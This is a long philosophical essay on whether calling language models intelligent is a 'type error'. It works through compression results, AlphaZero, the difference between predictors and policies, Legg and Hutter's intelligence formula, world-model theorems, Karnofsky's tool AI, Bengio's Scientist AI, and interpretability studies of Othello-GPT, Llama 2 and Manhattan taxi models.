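−Σᵢ log₂ P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

A letter with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to encode, and a letter with a probability of 0.25 takes two. The number of bits is the pre-training penalty expressed in different units, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

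Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the ordinary compression program gzip. Although its training data was mainly text, it also compressed images more than PNG, a lossless image format (58.5 per cent), and recorded speech more than FLAC, a lossless audio format (30.3 per cent). The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's results as 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, while its table gives 48.0 and 21.0. But decompressing the files also requires the model, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes. If the weights are counted, the compressed Wikipedia file is about 140 times the size of the original.

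These results fit the JPEG comparison badly. The compression in the experiment is lossless, so any blur must be in how the weights relate to the training text. Chinchilla also helped to compress pictures and speech that were almost certainly not in its training data. In this respect a language model is more like the software that makes JPEGs than like a JPEG of one photograph, which doesn't help to compress another.

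Chiang himself doesn't think compression rules out understanding. He points out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. His complaint that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, hadn't done this is about performance rather than type error. The model got only about ten per cent of sums with five-digit numbers right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1.

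Resaving a JPEG makes it worse each time, so he predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep generated text out of GPT-4's training data. He wrote that if models start producing output as good as their input, "the analogy of lossy compression will no longer be applicable".

### Shevlin's reply

The philosopher Henry Shevlin, in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness* (2026), replies that this has more or less happened. Within a couple of years, developers were routinely training leading models on generated text, and careful tests showed that such training can improve the models. Shevlin adds that a JPEG is static, whereas language models deliberate and generate. He also argues that anyone who relied on the comparison would have had little reason to expect gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad or new mathematical proofs.

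The point about training data is strong, though developers don't feed everything a model writes back into training. They can keep only the programs that run and the answers that are correct, and this selection adds information that the model's raw output lacked. Sorting through copies of a JPEG can't restore the lost detail, so the comparison fails here by Chiang's own standard.

Being static only weakly distinguishes an image file from a language model, because the model's weights don't change during use either, and the file also needs a running program to display the picture. The ability to generate doesn't set the model apart by itself, because any compressor can generate. Delétang and colleagues turned gzip into a generator by treating data it could compress to a short length as probable, then used it to complete half-finished pictures. It produced new pictures, though they were much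 noisier than those from the language model Chinchilla.

The new proofs are better evidence. A blurry copy of the web might contain a garbled version of a known proof, but not a correct proof that nobody had written down. At least in mathematics, the new proofs also count against Bjarnason's claim that modelling text can't lead to discovery. And a long, correct chain of new steps would be very hard to explain if language models were nothing but lossy statistical summaries that had to learn each link between a context and a token independently, as the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat describes them in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*.

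But Shevlin shows only that a language model isn't like a photograph. A weather simulation is dynamic and generates forecasts that nobody had thought of, yet it still represents the weather without understanding it. A defender of the type-error argument can compare language models to simulations instead of JPEGs. Calling a model "deliberative" won't settle the matter, since the defender will say its written reasoning is just more output for people to interpret.

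### AlphaZero

The comparison with a summary of human data fails for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go, because DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look ahead and pick a move. AlphaZero began with random weights and played against itself. After each game, training shifted the move probabilities towards the moves that the search had favoured, and the estimate towards the actual result. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, and lost six.

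People designed AlphaZero and gave it the rules and the aim of winning, but no examples of good play. Its skill therefore can't be a compressed copy of human skill, and step 1 can't rely on the claim that trained models only store what people have written or done.

A defender of the type-error argument might call AlphaZero a map of chess. This is partly right, because its estimate of who will win can be accurate or inaccurate. But AlphaZero also uses this estimate to choose its moves, and a map doesn't choose or act.

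Step 1 therefore fits some trained systems much better than others. The fit is very good for a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature from past records, since forecasters use its output to represent the weather and can check it against the weather. Step 1 fits a base model fairly well, as a map of text and perhaps indirectly of the world. It fits a finished chatbot less well, because developers have also trained it by reward. For example, a polite refusal to help with a scam email is a poor prediction of what the web would contain, but developers train the chatbot to refuse. Learning to do what its developers want doesn't make the chatbot a map of what they want, just as a cook who learns to please customers hasn't drawn a map of their tastes.

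The defender could widen the word "representation" to cover all these systems. Duede describes a sense that might be wide enough. In this sense, which is common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is any internal mechanism that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. AlphaZero contains many such representations, but so does a chess grandmaster's brain. If containing them were enough to rule out understanding, grandmasters wouldn't understand chess.

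## What an agent has that a map lacks

Unlike an atlas, AlphaZero chooses moves. We can more easily check whether that makes them different types of thing if we use "type" as programmers do. A function's type is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, so a function from surnames to their lengths has a different type from a function from numbers to their square roots. If calling a model intelligent is literally a type error, models and intelligent agents should turn out to be functions of different types.

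### Predictors and policies

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a predictor. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent as a policy, where the history is everything the agent has observed and done and the rewards it has received. Written as functions, the two look like this:

- Predictor: tokens so far → probabilities over tokens
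- Policy: history so far → probabilities over actions

If the history is a text and the actions are tokens, a language model and an agent have the same type. Software that accepts one will accept the other, so developers can put a language model in a loop that carries out its commands without converting the model first. Treating a language model as an agent is therefore not a type error in the programmer's sense.

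A critic can reply that a type check misses some confusions between different kinds of things. A program will add a length in feet to a length in metres because both are numbers, but the total is meaningless. The probability that a word comes next and the probability of taking an action might be just as different, even though they have the same format. Comparing how training produces each one shows how much they differ.

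### The same push from a text and from a reward

Suppose a model has read "At the station, turn" and gives "left" a probability of 0.7, "right" 0.2 and "back" 0.1. If the training text continues with "right", the pre-training penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training procedure then pushes the three scores behind these probabilities in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest. The push on the score of token *i* is

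(1 if *i* is the token in the text, otherwise 0) − P(*i*)

This gives −0.7 for "left", +0.8 for "right" and −0.1 for "back". Adding these amounts to the scores once would raise the probability of "right" from 0.2 to about 0.5. Real training changes the scores in much smaller steps, by adjusting the weights that produce them.

Now suppose the same model steers a delivery robot. It samples "right", the robot reaches its destination, and the model earns a reward of 1. The simplest rule for learning from reward, a policy-gradient rule called REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the same expression, with the sampled token in place of the token in the text:

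reward × [(1 if *i* is the token the model sampled, otherwise 0) − P(*i*)]

With a reward of 1, the push is again (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1). Nobody could tell from the push alone whether a person wrote "right" or the model picked it and earned a reward.

Training on text and training on reward still differ in who produced the tokens the model learns from. The model can learn from a token in a text even if it gave that token a very low probability. With reward, it learns only from tokens it samples itself. If it gave "right" a probability of one in a million, it would almost never turn right and so would almost never earn the reward. But reward can strengthen a choice that no person has ever written down.

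Pre-training and training on reward also weight updates differently. In pre-training, every token counts the same, whether the sentence is true, false or a joke. In training on reward, the push is multiplied by the reward, so a reward of 0 produces no push and a reward of −1 reverses the push towards "right" to (+0.7, −0.8, +0.1). Suppose 70 per cent of texts continue with "left", 20 per cent with "right" and 10 per cent with "back", and the model's probabilities already match. Over many repetitions of pre-training, the pushes average out to zero and the probabilities stay at those frequencies. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for "right" and nothing for the others, the average push is (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02), and training continues in that direction until "right", the option with the highest reward, has nearly all the probability.

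Finally, an agent's outputs change its later inputs. A robot that turns right, for example, sees a different street from one that turns left. A language model's predictions don't have this effect in pre-training, because the next word comes from the text regardless of what the model predicted. A chatbot is somewhere in between, even without tools, since each token it samples becomes part of its next input and the user's reply depends on what it wrote.

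The first two differences concern how the model got its weights, and the third concerns what people have connected it to. These differences are real, but they don't change the function's type. A developer can add rewards or a robot to a predictor, whereas no training could give the number two a colour. If these are the only differences between a map-like model and an agent, engineers regularly turn the first into the second.

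### Predictors of agents

A predictor trained without reward may still come close to being a policy if its training text records what agents said and did. Predicting an agent's next action and then taking it is a way of imitating that agent. Andreas tested a very simple version of this idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, with no label showing which kind of author wrote it.

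Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 such articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the kind who believed everything. Andreas could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal numbers halfway through an article. Setting these numbers at the start to their average for the first kind of author made the network produce that author's statements 89 per cent of the time.

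The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since one article could contradict the next. Andreas concludes that it was not itself an agent with something to communicate, but could easily be made to act like one. The same seems to hold for larger models. Andreas describes a test of questions that people on the internet usually get wrong, on which a language model gave about 38 per cent truthful answers with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

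A base model can contain a great deal of information about how goals lead to actions without having a stable goal itself, and the text it receives can supply one. A defender of the type-error argument can fairly say that a novel also contains information about its characters' goals. But a model can also generate what Professor Smith would say to a new question, which a novel can't do. Whether the professor in the output is a better candidate for intelligence than the network is a separate question.

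### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, written as a policy.
- μ is an environment, a function that takes the history so far and returns probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward.
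- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's overall score, which they call its universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra digit in its shortest description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 digits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights reward agents that also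 prefer simpler explanations.

The resulting order is often sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, because it can exploit basic patterns almost anywhere. But that program would fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Climbing the slide brings no reward, and sliding down on the next turn brings sixteen times the reward for resting at the bottom on that turn. A program that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom, so one that looks two turns ahead scores higher.

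Legg and Hutter's formula scores only policies, which choose an action in response to a history. An atlas has no score because it doesn't choose actions, though a driver with an atlas has one. A predictor has no score either until someone decides that its outputs count as actions, for example by setting up an environment that rewards accurate forecasts. Legg and Hutter call an environment passive if the agent's outputs don't affect what happens next. They think tests in passive environments are too limited, because succeeding in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

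Under the formula, the same language model has a score when its outputs count as actions and no score when they don't. This doesn't establish the type-error argument, because a model's ability to reason might exist before anyone connects the model to anything. An engine on a workbench similarly has no top speed, but it already has the power that will make a car fast or slow. The formula can't show whether an unconnected model has this ability, because it defines intelligence by results.

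Two other features of the formula are awkward for the type-error argument. Legg and Hutter score an agent only on its performance, regardless of how it works inside, so even an impossibly large table of stored responses would get a high score if it performed well. The formula also places the goal in the environment, which issues the rewards. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate framework would have a separate system for interpreting events as good or bad, as pain does in people. But under their formula, an agent can get a high score without any goal except to collect whatever rewards the environment offers.

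The formula is more useful as a definition than as a test. No program can calculate K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. None of this affects the point about policies, because any other weights would still apply to the results of actions.

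### Why general agents contain maps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have a model of the world. If being a map ruled out being an agent, one might instead expect agents to get by without maps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came close to saying this in "Intelligence without representation" (1991), where he argued that the world is its own best model and that a robot can simply keep looking at it.

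Their theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the world's rules don't change over time. The agent is a function that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences.

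The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

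√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle 101 steps and about 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model of the world.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent must pull it a hundred times and can choose between two goals: that the door opens at most *r* times, or that it opens more than *r* times. A competent agent will choose "more than" if *r* is 10 and "at most" if *r* is 60. It switches when *r* is about 30, which shows that the probability is about 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state and action produces a complete model of how the world responds, without anyone looking inside the agent.

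Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents they trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The procedure still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. A second theorem shows that these agents' choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities of different outcomes. An agent choosing between two doors has to know which is more likely to lead outside, but not whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8. A system can therefore be very good at immediate choices without having a world model in this sense. The first theorem also doesn't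 cover environments that the agent can see only in part, which include nearly all of those where language models act.

The theorem also doesn't show the converse, that anything with a world model is an agent. A table listing the probability of every change in the 20-state world would be a perfect world model, but it would do nothing. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

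They describe planning as a process that starts with a world model and a goal and produces a policy. On this account, an agent that plans has two things a map lacks, a goal and some way of getting from the map and the goal to an action. Finding a map inside a system is also no evidence against its being an agent, since every agent that meets the theorem's conditions has one.

### Google Maps as a tool

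A system might also have a map and a way of using it but no goal. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, which was concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample is Google Maps, which he calls "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best. If the user dislikes the result, the program has no goal that would lead it to trick them into accepting it.

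Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays this action, along with the reasons for it and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He says it would be a "category error" to describe such a tool as wanting something. Proponents of the type-error argument make the same objection to describing a model as intelligent, but Karnofsky calls the tool intelligent.

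His example also shows why comparing models to atlases is odd. An atlas shows the roads, but the driver has to find a route. Google Maps contains a map and also searches it for routes, so it does part of what earned the driver credit in the original comparison. Putnam's point about the robot's joke counts against crediting Google's engineers instead, since they built the program but didn't find the route. One can also deny that finding routes takes any intelligence, but then drivers with atlases deserve less credit too.

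People have used the same comparison to play down language models. *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee*, a newsletter by someone who works on making language models behave well, treats the two products as differing mainly in scale and in what they learned to produce. This described early chatbots better than it describes models that can act on their suggestions, such as by booking a trip. But even for early chatbots, it implies that the model lacked an animal's drives, not that it lacked intelligence.

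Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, had argued that a system that only answers questions still needs goals, because it has to decide what to think about and pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software already does such things without goals. I think they are partly talking about different things. A search needs a standard for what counts as a good answer, but that standard needn't include a preference about what happens afterwards. Google Maps, for example, ranks a 20-minute route above a 30-minute one but does nothing to get the user to take the faster one.

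Several readers of the repost pointed out that it is easy to turn a tool into an agent. One imagined a program that works out a plan for peace on earth and then prompts the user to press Enter to achieve it. This is a good objection to relying on tools for safety, but it doesn't count against their intelligence, since all the difficult thinking happens before anyone presses the key.

### Scientist AI

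Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more ambitious system of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence, which includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it.
- Affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do to the world.
- Goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others.

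They want to keep the first, greatly limit the second and eliminate the third. To show that intelligence doesn't require affordances, they cite people with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. The example doesn't show that intelligence can exist without goals, because these people still have many goals.

Scientist AI would have two components. One is a world model that proposes theories to explain the available data, and gives each a probability according to how simple it is and how well it fits. The other is an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over the theories:

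P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory), summed over theories

If two theories are equally probable, and one gives a medicine an 80 per cent chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the probability of harm is 40 per cent. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and the data, so the system would have no choice about its answer. In practice, a neural network would approximate the calculation, and more computing power should bring it closer to the correct value.

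Bengio and colleagues' account of goals fits the example of the robot at the station. They say that a system trained to match the frequencies in its data has no preference, but that one trained to count one category twice as heavily as another does. If the two categories are equally common, the double weight moves the system's probability for the favored category from one half to two thirds, and nothing in the data justifies the change. By the same standard, they hold that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, and that instruction training and human feedback typically make it goal-directed.

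They are also careful about outputs that change later inputs. A published election forecast can affect the election, so a system trained on the accuracy of such forecasts might come to favour predictions that make themselves true. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. Another is to make training independent of the system's effects on the real world. But they accept that a user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results.

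Scientist AI challenges the type-error argument because it would be as close to a pure representation as its designers could make it, yet they describe its purpose as understanding. Their description doesn't prove that it would understand anything, but a system that explained new data, answered questions nobody had asked before and accurately estimated its own uncertainty would meet most ordinary standards for understanding a subject. A critic who says it wouldn't understand because it has no goals has to explain what goals would add.

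### Whether intelligence needs goals

Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This seems wrong about systems that answer questions. Someone who asks Scientist AI why a bridge collapsed can observe the quality of the answer and may benefit from it a great deal. The goal in this case belongs to the person asking rather than to the system.

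A better argument is that real understanding requires inquiry, and inquiry requires goals. A scientist notices that something doesn't fit, cares about finding out why, and designs an experiment. A system that waits for questions might never do this. Karnofsky answers that a tool can treat its data as fixed, and can report that more data would help and how to get it. This explains how a tool could design the experiment, but not how it could care about the answer. However, caring doesn't seem necessary for understanding the result, since a bored student can understand a proof.

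Drexler (2019) goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that it is misleading to imagine advanced AI as the mind of an agent pursuing its own ends. His essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* describes intelligence as a capacity for solving problems, which many separate systems can supply without any of them having a will. He also notes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Someone who can't form new memories may keep an adult's expertise, so even a person can have one ability without the other.

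I find it more plausible that intelligence needs some standard of success than that it needs goals of its own. Without a standard, solving a problem would be no different from producing output. But the standard can come from a user, a training procedure or the question itself, as when a student takes an exam they don't care about. Understanding may need even less, if it mainly means having an accurate picture of something and being able to draw conclusions from it.

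The defender of the type-error argument therefore has to choose what an atlas lacks. If it lacks goals, the argument may apply to base models and Scientist AI, but it is much weaker against models trained by reward. If it lacks any ability to use what it represents, then Google Maps already has some of that ability. The defender could add that only a conscious being or a member of a human practice can really use anything, but that would be a new premise, which the comparison with atlases doesn't support.

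Google Maps also differs from a language model in how it was made. Google's engineers wrote the program that searches the map, so they know that the program contains a map and uses it. Nobody wrote a map or a search into a language model. If a model has either, it developed during training, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

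## Maps found inside language models and whether the models use them

In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the most basic kind of belief as a map by which we steer. Someone who believes the bakery is on the left turns left when they want bread, while a street plan that nobody consults has no effect on where anyone goes. If Ramsey was right, the important question about a system that contains maps is whether it steers by them. The type-error argument rests on the assumption that a trained model supplies the map and a person does all the steering.

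Researchers have tested this assumption by trying to decode maps from a model's internal numbers, changing those maps to see whether the output changes to match, and checking whether the maps still help the model on new tasks. Decoding alone is the weakest evidence because the model may not use the information it contains, just as scientists can decode centuries of rainfall from an oak's rings even though the oak does not use that record.

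### Probes and interventions

When a network processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, depend on the text. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations alone, such as whether a verb is in the past tense.

A successful probe may not show that a model represents a piece of information, because the probe may have worked it out from other information in the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes this worry for a model trained on a board game. The model's activations might record only the moves so far, and a probe could learn the rules and work out the position from those moves, even if the model never did. Researchers can guard against this by using a simple probe, such as a linear one, which only multiplies each activation by a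 fixed factor and adds up the results. They can also train the same probe on a network with random weights, whose activations still preserve some information about the input. If the probe does much better on the trained network, the difference must come from something the network learned.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the activations partway through the calculation, let the network finish, and see what happens to the output. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the text is "I ate these", so the next word should be more likely to be "apples" than "apple". If researchers edit the activations from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, they have good evidence that the model was using the information about whether the noun is singular or plural.

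The evidence may hold only in the context where it was tested. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), an edit shifted a model's answers about chakras one way when the prompt was otherwise empty and the opposite way in the middle of a full conversation.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

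Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give it the rules or any information about the board, and each playable square was just one of 60 tokens. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move.

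They then trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. It misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. If Othello-GPT used its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Measured against those moves, its new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions.

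The edits also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT couldn't have copied the legal moves for these positions from its training games, because the positions never occur in those games.

This probe was itself a small neural network, and linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black performs poorly. Training linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead raised accuracy from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. The researchers could then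 change a disc's recorded owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

This result is awkward for the view that a representation gets its content from its users, because Nanda and colleagues had to discover the key to Othello-GPT's board rather than choose it, as people do for a street map. Li and colleagues had looked for a code based on black and white, but the network was already using a different one.

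Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT doesn't rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of a game, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler shortcut may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the model's late-game predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so it probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

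Other networks learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that all of them learned its layout. But Othello is a very small world, and its whole state follows from the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein compare its rules to a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others. Othello-GPT therefore shows that a predictor can build and use a map of something that never appears in its training data, but it doesn't show that a predictor can map the world people write about.

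### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, a family of Meta language models. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They also trained probes for smaller areas and for several kinds of date.

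They measured the accuracy of the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On names that the probes hadn't seen in training, the largest model, with 70 billion weights, scored:

- 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City.
- 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died.
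- 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.
- 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines.

High scores for places don't prove that the model contains a map. The model might only encode which country each place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Leaving the country out of training raised this share from 7 per cent to 16 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself organises places spatially, and that the probe mainly learns to convert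 the model's coordinates into ours.

They had much less evidence that Llama 2 uses this information. They found a single unit in the smallest model whose activation tracked release dates. They gave the model an unfinished sentence saying that a well-known work "was written in 19", and set the unit to different values. This changed the most likely next token in all three examples they showed, which were a song, a film and a book. They acknowledged that a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses what the probe finds, and that they had barely begun to study how the model uses these maps.

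The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but denied that they showed a world model. He pointed out that people had extracted rough geography from text with much simpler methods since at least 2009, which is possible because sentences about Dallas and Austin tend to be about Texas. He also noted that the published map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. His collaborator Ernie Davis added that the map represented longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no indication that the two ends meet.

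These last two complaints may be about the probe rather than the model. A linear probe for longitude puts places on a straight line even if the model arranges them in a circle, and it can misread a location that the model represents correctly. But Davis also proposed a better test: asking the model for the distance between a city that the map puts in the ocean and one that it puts in the right place. If the model uses this map, its answer should be wrong in the way the map predicts. Davis bet heavily that it wouldn't be, and Marcus concluded that a model nobody can use for other purposes is "scarcely worthy of the name".

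Newer work has come closer to Davis's test but has not settled the bet. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) used 249 place names and swapped activations between prompts about being "near" a place and prompts about being a stated number of miles from it. In the preliminary results, the strongest effects seemed to come from how the model processed the number. The effects of the words "miles from" were weaker and more spread out across the network.

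*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could describe parts of Los Angeles and London withheld from their training. Models given each location as written coordinates did well on places in their training data, but models given it as a continuous numerical signal did better in the withheld areas. Correct answers about familiar places are therefore poor evidence that a model has a map it can extend to new places.

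### The taxi model that lost its place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, produced the best-known evidence that a model can perform well without a coherent map. They generated routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides, wrote each route as a list of directions, and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random routes. All three predicted legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys it hadn't seen.

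Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the position, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

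Vafa and colleagues therefore used a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be legal after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on random routes scored 0.50 and the others scored 0.10 and 0.05. They also reconstructed each network's implied street map from the routes it produced. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A correct map with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

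Detours exposed the same weakness. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. When they replaced half the turns, the share fell to zero. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74 per cent with three quarters replaced.

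Vafa and colleagues had mostly used the networks' outputs to judge their maps. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a very accurate map of Manhattan. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, when the taxi was there. They could also tell which intersection each street led to, with 89 per cent accuracy.

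They tested whether the network used this map by changing the taxi's position on it. In each test, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and they edited the activations to put it at another intersection that was also one turn away but required a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new location in 93 per cent of 200 tests. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

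The network also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed the compass to point north, the taxi went north. When they removed it, the turns remained legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had a good map but failed Vafa and colleagues' tests because it lost track of where the taxi was. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can override it. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but may be illegal at the taxi's actual location. This happened mostly when the taxi had already made many turns and was still far from its destination, a situation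 that was very rare in training.

Many of these slips did no harm, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns, and a turn that is legal at one is legal at the other. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the success rate with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

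This also explains why Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random errors was misleading. The comparison made it unlikely that the network had a correct map and made only occasional slips unrelated to its location. But a driver with a perfect map who sometimes misjudges where they are will make systematic errors, and a map reconstructed from their route can be very strange.

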